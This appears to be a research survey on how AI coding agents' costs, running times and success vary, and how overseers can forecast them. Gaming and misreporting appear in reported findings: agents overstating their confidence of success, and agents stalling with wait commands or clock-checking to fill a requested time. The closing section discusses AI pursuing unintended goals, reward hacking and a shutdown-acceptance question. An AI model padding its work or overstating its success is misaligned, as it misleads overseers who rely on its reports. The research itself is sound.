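The largest body of evidence on token use comes from Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*. They ran eight models four times on each problem in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real faults in open-source software, using the same harness for all 16,000 runs. The models all came out in 2025 and included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

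The agents used over a thousand times as many tokens as a conversation about code, and nearly all of these were input tokens, the text that the model reads. At every step the harness sends the model the full history of the run. If each step adds the same amount of text, the model reads 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 times that amount over n steps, so a run with twice as many steps uses nearly four times as many tokens. Cost grows less steeply than tokens because providers charge much less for text that their servers have recently processed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, rereading such text was still the largest part of the cost in every phase of the work.

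Across 500 problems, the most expensive of a model's four runs on a problem used, on average, about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. The largest difference between runs on the same problem was a factor of 30. An overseer who budgeted for twice the cost of a cheap run would be about right on a typical problem, but on a rare one the budget would be too low by more than a factor of ten.

Trivedi and Schmitt found similar variation with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a different harness. They wrote 33 programming tasks and ran each ten times on a tidy version of the software and ten times on an untidy one. Among ten runs, the highest input token count was typically 2.5 times the lowest. On one task, the ten runs on the tidy version ranged from 1.4 million to 10.6 million input tokens. Tidier code reduced average input tokens by 7% without changing the success rate, a small reduction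 compared with the differences between repeated runs under the same conditions.

More expensive runs were only slightly more accurate. Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a problem by cost, and found that accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. When they ranked the runs by output tokens, accuracy declined in the runs that used more tokens. The expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files, which suggests that the agent was going back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

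Across different problems, high token use is a clearer sign of likely failure, since the problems that used the most tokens had the lowest success rates. All eight models failed on 100 of the 500 problems, and they generally used more tokens on those than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens per run for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models kept searching and retrying because they couldn't reliably recognise problems they were unable to solve.

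When a run costs more than usual, an overseer learns something about the problem but little about whether this run will do worse than another attempt at it. Repeated edits to one file would be a more specific sign that the run itself is going badly, although Bai and colleagues note that some expensive runs contain little repetition.

### Asking the agent what it will spend

Bai and colleagues also had each agent estimate its own token use before starting. The agent was given one worked example and could explore the software and run existing tests, but it had to produce an estimate instead of a repair. The highest correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, for the output tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even these estimates accounted for only about 15% of the variation in actual use (0.39 squared).

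Every model underestimated token use. The error was worst for input tokens, where the estimates stayed within a narrow range while actual use ran into the millions. Without the worked example, the estimates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were even lower, and their correlations with actual use fell to between 0.12 and 0.21. The example therefore did not cause the underestimation. Most of the other models often gave no estimate without an example.

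Estimates can also be expensive. An estimate cost less than 6% as much as the task itself with GPT-5.2, about a third as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and more than twice as much with two older Claude models. The estimates improved with each generation of Claude, so models released since may do better. Bai and colleagues think even rough estimates could identify tasks likely to be expensive, so that a person can approve them first.

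The benchmark includes experts' ratings of how long a professional developer would need for each problem, but these also only weakly predicted token use. Of the problems rated at more than an hour, 11% took fewer tokens than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes.

### Does the spread simply follow the average?

If the variation in cost were always proportional to the average cost, an overseer who knew the average would learn nothing more by measuring the variation. The best evidence on whether this is so comes from *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026), which tested one model, Kimi K3, on five problems from SWE-bench Verified. Smékal prepared twelve descriptions of each problem, ranging from a full specification to the raw output of a failed test, and including one that gave away the solution. The model ran fifteen times on each description at each of three reasoning settings,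 for a total of 2,700 runs.

Cutting a full specification down to a short description of what the user wanted raised the average cost by about 30%, ranging from 13% on one problem to 115% on another. Changing the description did not measurably change the spread between identical runs.

Smékal measured this spread with the geometric standard deviation, which is the exponential of the standard deviation of the logarithms of the runs' costs. The typical value was 1.34. This means that if a run typically costs $1, about two thirds of runs will cost between $0.75 (1 divided by 1.34) and $1.34.

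The spread in dollars rose almost in proportion to the average cost. Smékal found a slope of 1.08 on a graph with logarithmic scales, where exact proportion would give a slope of 1. Doubling the average cost therefore multiplies the spread by 2.11, so the spread relative to the average grows by only 6%. Smékal concludes that the only way to make an agent's spending more predictable is to reduce it.

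The results of Bai and colleagues partly support this. Their models differed greatly in average consumption, but for each one, the most expensive of four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Costly problems also varied more from run to run, which Bai and colleagues took as a sign that agents become less stable on complex tasks. But if spread is proportional to cost, runs on a costly problem will differ by more tokens even when the agent is no less stable.

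Variation of this size hardly matters for a monthly budget. A spread of 1.34 corresponds to a coefficient of variation of about 30% for a single run. Over 1,000 independent runs of the same kind, the differences mostly cancel and the coefficient of variation of the total is about 1%, so a budget can be based almost entirely on the average cost.

Making an agent cheaper doesn't make the cost of a single run much more predictable relative to the usual cost. Halving the cost of every run halves the spread in dollars, but a run is almost as likely as before to cost twice the usual amount. Similarly, someone who promises a result within twice the usual time is no more likely to meet the deadline when the average running time falls, because the deadline gets shorter too.

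The conclusion is also broader than the experiment supports. Kimi K3 solved four of the five problems at least 98% of the time and the fifth 86% of the time, so Smékal saw few of the failures that tend to be expensive. A limit of 120 steps and 4 dollars would also have cut short any extreme run. Resource consistency measures spread relative to the average, so if the two were proportional, it should stay the same on harder questions. Rabanser and colleagues found that it fell for most models. Spread therefore seems roughly proportional to the average in successful runs on ordinary coding tasks, but not for agents in general.

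The study also suggests that a trial run is a better way to estimate costs than asking the agent. Smékal used four problems to learn which combinations of description and reasoning setting were relatively expensive, then did a single trial run on the fifth problem, which cost about 11 cents. The resulting predictions of the other combinations' average costs had a typical error of 36%, compared with 161% without a trial run, and a correlation of 0.72 with the cost of individual runs. A budget would still have to be 1.9 times the prediction to cover the true average in 90% of cases.

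### What web services do about slow responses

Operators of large web services have long dealt with a similar problem, in which most requests are fast and a few are very slow. *The Tail at Scale* (Dean and Barroso, 2013) describes the practice at Google and reports response times as percentiles, because an average hides the slow requests that users notice.

Rare delays become common when one job depends on many parts. In an example from "The Tail at Scale", a server usually answers in 10 milliseconds, but one answer in 100 takes a second. A job that needs answers from 100 such servers at once has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37 chance of avoiding a slow answer, so 63% of jobs take a second or more. Even if only one answer in 10,000 is slow, a job that needs 2,000 servers is delayed almost one time in five.

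Agents mostly take their steps one after another. A delay at one step therefore postpones every later step, as Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling Readiness from Release for Tail-Aware Scheduling of Agentic LLM Workflows*, and the delays add up. If an agent makes the same 100 calls in sequence, 37% of jobs have no slow calls and take about 1 second, another 37% have one slow call and take about 2 seconds, and the remaining 26% take 3 seconds or more. As in the parallel case, 63% of jobs are delayed, but a single slow call only doubles the total time instead of multiplying it by 100.

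This calculation assumes a fixed number of calls, but the number an agent makes varies, because a misleading search result at one step may lead to twenty further steps.

### Why duplicate runs are a poor remedy

Dean and Barroso argue that engineers should build services that tolerate delays, because nobody can remove every cause of delay from a large system. One of their main techniques is to send a second copy of a request to another server if the first server has not answered within a short time, and to use whichever answer comes first. In a Google test that read 1,000 values from 100 servers, this reduced the 99.9th percentile response time from 1,800 milliseconds to 74 while sending only 2% more requests.

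Reading a value twice does no harm, but if a company starts a second invoice agent because the first is slow, both may pay the supplier. Cancelling the slower agent may come too late or leave a booking half changed. Dean and Barroso recommend these techniques mainly for requests that don't make critical changes to stored data.

Duplicates would be less useful for agents than for servers even without this danger. A second server is usually fast because the delay on the first had nothing to do with the request, but if an agent is slow because the task is hard, a second agent will probably be slow too. Agents, unlike servers, may also return different results, and the first to finish need not have the better one. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, the cheapest of four runs was slightly less accurate than the second cheapest.

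The technique is still safe for steps that change nothing outside the run. A model's reply is only text until the harness acts on it, so the harness can send the same prompt to two servers and act on only one reply. Two coding agents can also work on separate copies of the software, as long as somebody keeps only one result.

Better scheduling can shorten delays without repeating any work. The usual software sends each step to the model's server as soon as the step is ready. When the server is busy, steps wait in its queue, where the agents' software can no longer reorder them. Feng and colleagues hold steps back until the server has room, then give priority to runs that are already late and to steps that need little computation. In tests that replayed recorded runs of software-engineering agents, this reduced the 95th percentile of completion time by up to 71% under heavy load and made little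 difference under light load. The method shortens only the waiting time, since the agent still takes the same steps.

Waiting can be a large part of an agent's running time. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (Anwar and Keshvadi, 2026) compared older versions of two widely used programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, on the same hardware. With default settings, the median wait for the first token of a reply was up to 64 times as long with vLLM as with SGLang. Much of the gap came from a setting that controls whether the server splits long prompts into pieces. With that setting matched, the programs' capacities differed by less than 5%. Near full load, the median wait was still 12 times as long with vLLM, because it couldn't quite keep up with incoming requests and its queue kept growing.

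An overseer should record tokens as well as running time. If a run took much longer than usual but used a normal number of tokens, the likely cause is a slow server or tool. If it also used many more tokens than usual, the agent itself did more work.

### From spread to deadlines

A spread such as 1.34 can be turned into percentiles by assuming that running times are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This is a natural first guess when many influences each lengthen or shorten a run by some percentage. If the median is m and the geometric standard deviation is g, the 95th percentile is m × g^1.645 and the 99th is m × g^2.326. The exponents are the points on the standard bell curve below which 95% and 99% of values fall.

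For two agents with a median running time of 10 minutes, the results in minutes are:

| Geometric standard deviation | Mean | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | 10.4 | 16 | 20 |
| 2 | 12.7 | 31 | 50 |

The mean running times differ by little more than 2 minutes, but the 99th percentiles differ by 30 minutes. If an overseer investigated every run longer than 20 minutes, 1% of the first agent's normal runs would be flagged, compared with 16% of the second's, and most of the second agent's alarms would probably be false.

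The lognormal assumption fits the middle of the published data fairly well. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs typically costs twice as much as the cheapest, which matches a lognormal distribution with a spread of about 1.4. Trivedi and Schmitt found that the most expensive of ten costs 2.5 times as much as the cheapest, which matches a spread of about 1.35. Both values are close to the 1.34 that Smékal measured. Before calculating their averages, Trivedi and Schmitt discarded every run more than 50% above or below the median for its task, which removed 9.7% of runs. A lognormal distribution with a spread of 1.34 would have about 9% of runs outside those limits.

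A lognormal distribution fits the extremes less well. Bai and colleagues had 4,000 groups of four runs, with one group for each pairing of model and problem. If the spread were 1.4 in every group, the widest gap within any group would be a factor of about 7, but they report a factor of 30. Smékal reads that figure as a comparison between runs of the same model on the same problem. If it compares different models, some of the gap comes from differences between the models. Otherwise, either a few problems have a much larger spread than the rest, or extreme runs are more common than in a lognormal distribution.

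Tails are likely to be worse than the table suggests when some runs get stuck. Suppose that 97% of an agent's runs follow the first row of the table, while 3% loop until the harness stops them after two hours. The median barely changes, and the 95th percentile rises only from 16 minutes to 18, but the 99th percentile rises from 20 minutes to 120. An overseer who tracked only the median and the 95th percentile would see almost no sign of the stuck runs. A resource consistency score based on successful runs would not reflect them either.

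## Forecasting an agent's success, cost and running time

An overseer can manage an agent whose runs vary if the variation is predictable. If an invoice agent takes five minutes on most batches and an hour on some, a clerk who knows in advance which batches will be slow can plan around them. The forecast may come from the agent itself, from a separate model trained on past runs, or from a person, such as the clerk who noticed that agent A fails on foreign invoices.

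### Scoring a forecast of success

A forecast of success is a probability, and there are three common ways to score it.

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual success rate. For example, of the runs it gives an 80% chance of success, 80% succeed. To measure calibration error, testers group the runs by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

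Discrimination is the ability to rank likely successes above likely failures. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so a lower score is better.

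Suppose an agent enters 1,000 invoices and gets 900 right. It might state its confidence in any of these ways:

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every invoice | 0 | 0.5 | 0.090 |
| 99% on the 900 correct ones, 95% on the 100 wrong ones | 0.104 | 1 | 0.090 |
| 100% on the correct ones, 0% on the wrong ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the agent is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for deciding which invoices to check because they are all the same. In the second row, it is far too confident about its mistakes, yet a clerk who checks everything rated below 97% will catch them all. The Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination, does not distinguish the two cases here.

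The Brier score rewards honest forecasts. If a run has probability p of succeeding and the agent gives a forecast of c, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², where lower is better. The second term is zero only when c equals p, so overstating or understating confidence worsens the expected score.

The first term is the lowest Brier score any forecaster can achieve, and it is higher for less consistent agents. For a forecast made before a run starts, p is the agent's success rate on that task over repeated runs. Outcome consistency equals 1 minus four times the average of p(1 − p), so the lowest possible score is (1 − outcome consistency)/4. This minimum is 0 for agent A, 0.09 for agent B, and between about 0.03 and 0.11 for the agents on Princeton's tracker.

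### Agents' forecasts of their own success

Rabanser and colleagues applied all three measures to the confidence ratings that agents gave after finishing a task. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models are worse than older ones. On tasks like GAIA's, a newer agent's average confidence is therefore closer to the share of answers it gets right, but its individual ratings are no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

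Their summary score for predictability is 1 minus the Brier score, which can rise even if the agent gets no better at predicting its own success. An agent that forecasts its average success rate for every task scores 0.75 if that rate is 50%, and 0.91 if it is 90%.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected estimates of the chance of success before, during and after runs on 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of the model that did the work made the estimates. After the run, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% of its runs had succeeded. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

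For all three models, estimates made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.64 compared with 0.51 to 0.58. The differences are within the margin of error, but seeing the finished work didn't help. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution makes the reviewing model too confident. During the work, confidence fell in most runs by GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude, but it fell about as much in runs that later succeeded as in runs that failed.

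With enough past results, an overseer can easily correct overconfidence by fitting a curve that converts each stated confidence into the success rate that usually goes with it. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this reduced the calibration error of the estimates made after the run from 0.42 to 0.01. But the conversion keeps the runs in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. The corrected forecasts are similar to the first row of the table in that they are almost perfectly calibrated but of little use for choosing which runs to check.

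An agent's past success rate can predict its future success better than the agent's own forecast does. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate their chance of success on command-line tasks before taking any action. GLM-5.2, a large open model, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded on 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B on none.

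On the easier of the two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21 and a success rate of 72.8%. Anyone who knew that rate and forecast 73% for every task would have scored 0.20. The small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40, whereas forecasting their average success rate for every task would have scored about 0.25.

### Difficult tasks and failing runs

Training can help an agent predict its own failures, though mainly by teaching it which tasks are hard. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state its confidence at each step of a simulated household task, using rewards based on the Brier score. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, with no loss in success rate. The trained agent could recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed one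 at the same task.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, argue that the usual way of testing forecasts hides this distinction. In their example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A forecaster that uses only the task's identity gives every run of the first task a 10% chance of failure and every run of the second a 90% chance. Its AUROC is 0.90 over all 20 runs, but 0.5 within either task, because every run of the same task has the same forecast.

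Large benchmarks make the effect stronger because almost every pair of a success and a failure comes from different tasks or different models (more than 99.93% of pairs in the data Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined). A forecast based only on difficulty reached an AUROC of up to 0.945, while methods that use the early part of a run scored between 0.50 and 0.55 when compared on runs of the same task by the same model. The signal grew stronger later in the run.

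Before a run, an overseer can use a forecast of difficulty to decide which tasks to give to a person or a stronger model. But the forecast is no reason to stop a particular run, so an alarm meant to stop individual runs needs other evidence.

A separate model can forecast a task's difficulty without running the agent. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) adapts a method from school exam design, in which the chance of success depends on the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. It estimates both from features of the agent and the task, so it can forecast success on a task that nobody has tried.

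Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, tested forecasts of task difficulty on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. The correlation between predicted and actual difficulty rankings was 0.40 when the forecaster was trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.23 on a benchmark left out of its training. Treating every task as equally difficult still gave an AUROC of 0.715, because some agents are better than others. A high AUROC from a test that mixes agents therefore shows little about whether a forecaster can identify which tasks are hard for a given agent.

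### Forecasting cost as the run unfolds

In experiments by Bai and colleagues, agents' estimates of their own token use correlated with actual use at 0.39 at most. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, September 2026) presents a separate forecaster that updates its estimate during the run. It uses the task description, the tokens billed so far, the results of recent tool actions, the agent's to-do list, and the text the model is currently writing. The forecasts come from small decision-tree models trained on past runs, so they need no extra calls to a language model.

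TokenCast makes forecasts at four points: before the task starts, before each call to the model, while the model is writing, and after each call. The first and last cover the whole task, and the middle two cover a single call.

Its method accounts for agents rereading their history. It divides the work into segments and predicts how many calls each will contain and how much text each will add to the history. If a segment adds 5,000 tokens and 20 more calls follow, those calls will read an extra 100,000 tokens in total. A long file opened early in a run therefore raises the forecast far more than the same file opened at the end.

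TokenCast also gives a range that should contain the number of tokens a run uses 90% of the time. It predicts the 5th and 95th percentiles, then checks these ranges against runs on tasks it has not trained on and widens them according to how far the actual totals fell outside. For example, if 90% of those runs ended no more than 60,000 tokens outside their range, a forecast of 100,000 to 400,000 tokens becomes 40,000 to 460,000. The lower end can never be below the number of tokens the run has already used.

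Ouyang and colleagues tested the method on 11,712 runs of 240 tasks with six models. They checked the ranges on tasks with many repeated runs:

| Forecast | Actual cost within the range | Average width in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TokenCast, before the task | 82.0% | 752,500 |
| Agents' own, before the task | 52.7% | 354,300 |
| TokenCast, after each call | 91.2% | 379,100 |
| Agents' own, after each call | 77.0% | 232,000 |

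The comparison favours TokenCast, because its ranges were widened in a way that the agents' ranges were not. The range predicted before a task starts is also too wide to be much use as a budget. The median coding run by GPT-5.4, one of the six models, used 245,000 or 315,000 tokens depending on the harness, although tasks with long documents used more.

TokenCast's point estimates were clearly better than the alternatives only once the run had begun. Their average error was 2.2% larger than that of the best alternative in each comparison before the task, but 27.8% smaller for estimates made after each call. On GPT-5.4's coding runs, the average error before the task was 144,000 tokens for TokenCast, 152,000 for the agent's own estimate, and 179,000 for always forecasting the median of past runs. The method is therefore more useful for monitoring a run than for approving a budget in advance,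 where it adds little.

TokenCast also needs training examples of the type of task it is forecasting. On types of task missing from its training data, its error after each call was 1.47 times that of the agents' own estimates. Training on 20 tasks of the new type reduced this ratio to 0.85.

### Asking an agent to work for a set time

A simpler option for running time is to tell the agent how long to work. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026) tested whether agents follow such instructions, using 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks. The three main agents were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness and Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. Each agent did each task three times, and the requested time usually quadrupled from one run to the next. The requests ranged from about a minute to 60 hours.

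The agents also forecast how long each task would take them without a requested time, and the researchers compared these forecasts with separate runs.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within 5% of the requested time | 63% | 39% | 4% |
| Typical error in following a request | 1.18 times | 1.77 times | 2.86 times |
| Increase in running time when the request was 16 times longer | 12.1 times | 5.0 times | 1.9 times |
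| Forecasts that were too high | 66% | 83% | 63% |
| Typical error in forecasts | 2.9 times | 3.8 times | 2.6 times |

Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to work. It ran over on 79% of the shortest time requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. The requested time affected it much more on open-ended work, such as speeding up a program that can always be made faster.

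To test whether the harness caused the difference, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the harnesses on 34 of the tasks, running Fable 5.1 in Codex and Astra in Claude Code. Most of the gap remained, so it came mainly from the models. The harness still mattered for precise timing, since the share of Astra's runs that finished within 5% of the requested time fell from 61% in Codex to 27% in Claude Code. Part of that drop may be because a different provider served the swapped runs.

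The agents overestimated their running times, whereas the token estimates in the experiments by Bai and colleagues were too low. Those experiments used older models, so the difference may not come from asking about time instead of tokens. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents, but the median running time was 6 minutes for Sol, 10 for Astra and 13 for Fable 5.1. Sol overestimated by a factor of about three on both short and long tasks, so dividing its forecasts by three would remove most of the bias, though individual forecasts would still be too high or too low.

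Chance differences between runs explain only a small part of these errors. If running times vary as much as costs did in Smékal's experiment, with a geometric standard deviation of 1.34, a perfect forecast of the typical time would still be wrong by a factor of about 1.26, whereas the agents' forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8.

Finishing on time doesn't show that an agent used the time well. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 158 of Astra's runs and found 14 in which the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command to wait. In another 74, it rechecked earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. On one exam question, Fable 5.1 had its answer about 20 seconds into a 75-second request, then kept checking the clock until the time was up.

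Extra time seldom improved the results either. The longest time requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, but Astra scored the same with both on 64% of tasks and higher with the longest on only 23%. One exception was a computer-use task on which Fable 5.1 scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

A requested time can therefore make an agent's finishing time predictable without making its work more predictable. If an agent fills an hour on every task, the overseer can no longer tell from the running time which tasks the agent found difficult.

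### What past behaviour can show about new conditions

Forecasts based on past runs get worse when the work changes, as the results on new benchmarks and new types of task show. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved how much an observer can infer in principle from an agent's behaviour. They assume that the agent always chooses the action with the best expected result according to its internal model of the world, and that this model is correct about the effects of each action under the conditions observed so far. The observer knows those effects exactly but can't see the model.

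Bellot and colleagues call the agent weakly predictable if, once the conditions change, the observer can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, P and Q. Two out of every five patients have good blood pressure. P helps both, and Q helps one. Of the other three, each treatment helps one. Then all the patients start taking a second drug that gives them good blood pressure.

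The observer can't tell from the AI's past behaviour what its model predicts for the three patients whose blood pressure has changed. In one possible model, P now helps two of them and Q helps none, so P is better overall, by four patients to one. In another, Q helps all three and P helps none, so Q is better overall, by four to two. Both models fit everything the observer has seen, so they can't rule out either treatment.

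The theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out an action when the change is known. In the example, the observer can rule out Q only if P would still be better in the worst case, where P helps none of the three changed patients and Q helps all of them. P would then help two patients in total and Q would help four, so the observer cannot rule out Q.

For simple cases like this one, where the observer has no other information about the patients and the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, the condition can be written as

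s × D > 1 − s,

where s is the share of past cases that already had the new condition and D is the difference between the two actions' success rates in those cases. Since D can't be more than 1, s has to be more than half. If 90% of past patients already had good blood pressure, a difference of just over 11 percentage points would be enough to rule out the worse treatment.

If the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, the observer can't rule out any action, however much of the agent's past behaviour they have recorded. Data about the new patients or observations of the agent in several different environments can narrow the possibilities. More possibilities remain if the agent's model is only approximately correct.

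These are worst-case results, because they allow for every model that fits the data, including very implausible ones. An observer can predict more by making further assumptions. For example, an observer who assumes that the second drug doesn't change how well P and Q work at a given blood pressure can predict that the AI will choose P, but can't tell from past behaviour alone whether that assumption holds in the AI's model.

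The agent in the theorem has no randomness in its preferences, and the observer has perfect knowledge of the old conditions. The uncertainty therefore does not come from variation between runs, and more runs under the old conditions would not reduce it. A company that plans to move its invoice agent to a new accounting system needs trial runs on the new system, however consistent the agent has been on the old one.

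## Consistent errors and random errors

Agent A makes the same mistakes on every run, while agent B's mistakes vary from run to run. Statisticians describe this difference using bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the target and the average of many attempts. Variance, as before, is the average squared distance of the attempts from their own average.

Suppose a person weighs 70 kilos. One scale shows 72 every time, so it has a bias of 2 and a variance of 0. Another shows 68 half of the time and 72 the other half. Its average is exactly right, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 4. The average squared error is 4 for both scales, in line with a general rule:

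error = bias² + variance.

Averaging ten readings from the second scale gives something close to 70. Averaging ten readings from the first still gives 72.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split the errors of AI models in this way. They call the share that comes from variance error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = variance / error.

The share of error due to variance is 0 for the first scale and 1 for the second. For a set of tasks, it is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors.

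"The Hot Mess of AI" examines how very capable AI systems are likely to fail. A long-standing worry in AI safety is that such a system will competently pursue a goal its makers did not intend, in which case its errors would be mostly bias. The alternative is a "hot mess", a system whose failures serve no goal and differ from run to run.

### When a run either succeeds or fails

Count a successful run as 1 and a failed run as 0, so that the target is 1, and let p be the chance of success. The average result is p, which gives

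bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p.

The error is simply the failure rate, and dividing the variance by it gives

error-incoherence = p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p.

On a single task, error-incoherence is therefore the same number as the success rate. An agent that improves from 50% to 99% raises its error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.99 while failing a fiftieth as often. (At 100% there is no error left to divide by.)

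Suppose we pick a failed run at random from several tasks and the agent tries the same task again. The chance that it succeeds is the sum of p(1 − p) over the tasks divided by the sum of 1 − p, where p is the agent's chance of success on each task. This is 0 for agent A and 0.9 for agent B.

Error-incoherence can differ greatly between agents with the same outcome consistency. In the earlier GAIA results, two agents had an outcome consistency of 0.84, but their success rates were 12.9% and 79.2%. Both have an average variance of (1 − 0.84)/4 = 0.04, and dividing this by their failure rates gives an error-incoherence of about 0.05 for the first and 0.19 for the second. Both figures are slightly too low, because measuring an agent over only a few runs makes it look more consistent than it is. Even so, most of the better agent's failures on GAIA are closer to A's than to B's, and trying again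 would fix only about one in four or five of them.

Hägele and colleagues scored programming tasks more finely, by the automated tests that each repaired program passed. Each test counts as 1 or 0, so the same derivation applies, and the error-incoherence of one test is the share of runs that pass it. When many tests are combined, a single run can dominate the result. Suppose an agent never fixes the fault in 30 runs, so one test always fails. In one of those runs, the agent also makes a typing error that stops the program from starting, and 100 tests that normally pass all fail. The error-incoherence is then 0.74, almost entirely because of that run. If the runs were scored only by whether the agent fixed the fault, it would be 0.

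### Longer reasoning and larger models

The experiments date from the summer of 2025 and used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, all well behind today's best. The tasks included GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions), MMLU (general knowledge) and SWE-bench Verified (500 programming problems). The models also answered safety questions, such as whether they would accept being disconnected.

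Most of the tests used at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, the prompt included one of ten different sets of worked examples, and each set was run three times. Some of the variance therefore came from changes to the prompt rather than from repeated runs of the same prompt.

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how much the model wrote, or how many actions it took, before finishing. The clearest result is that error-incoherence was higher on the questions with longer runs, for every model and type of task. The formula alone does not explain this, because those questions had lower success rates, and on a single task a lower success rate means lower error-incoherence. The few mistakes on short questions tended to recur when the model tried again, whereas success on long questions depended more on chance.

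They also split the runs of each question into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. Since accuracy was similar, the difference must come from how the runs failed. Either the longer runs failed on a wider range of questions instead of always on the same ones, or their wrong answers varied more.

Results on model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, error-incoherence fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise. Length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

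Both trends can arise from ordinary improvement. A model that always fails five of 100 easy questions and answers each of the others correctly 90% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.59. If a larger model still fails the same five but always answers the others correctly, its error-incoherence is 0. On a hard question, if a model's chance of answering correctly rises from 10% to 50%, its error-incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

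Hägele and colleagues also trained very small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models ended up closer to that point, and bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. The researchers concluded that the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. Because the models ran at temperature zero, two runs from the same starting point would have been identical, so the variance was between runs from different starting points.

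Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about goals that developers train for by mistake, and they think research on such problems becomes relatively more important. One example is reward hacking, where a model learns to score well in training without doing what its trainers wanted.

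### The dispute over the conclusion

The paper drew strong criticism on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI risk. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that the share of error due to variance doesn't measure how much error there is. A model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million counts as extremely incoherent, even though its total error is small. RobertM asked why that incoherence should reassure anyone that the model won't pursue a harmful goal.

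Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, agreed that this would be a better position. If such a model pursued a goal nobody had trained it for, the goal would probably differ between copies and change over time, so the bad behaviour would be less likely to have a cumulative effect.

The reply is reasonable for a model whose bias is known to be tiny, but high error-incoherence doesn't show that the bias is tiny. Suppose an agent always gets the same ten of 1,000 invoices wrong and makes no other mistakes. Its error-incoherence is 0. If it also starts to fail at random on 9% of the others, its error-incoherence rises to 0.82, though the ten consistent errors remain. An overseer worried about consistent errors needs to know how many there are, which error-incoherence doesn't measure.

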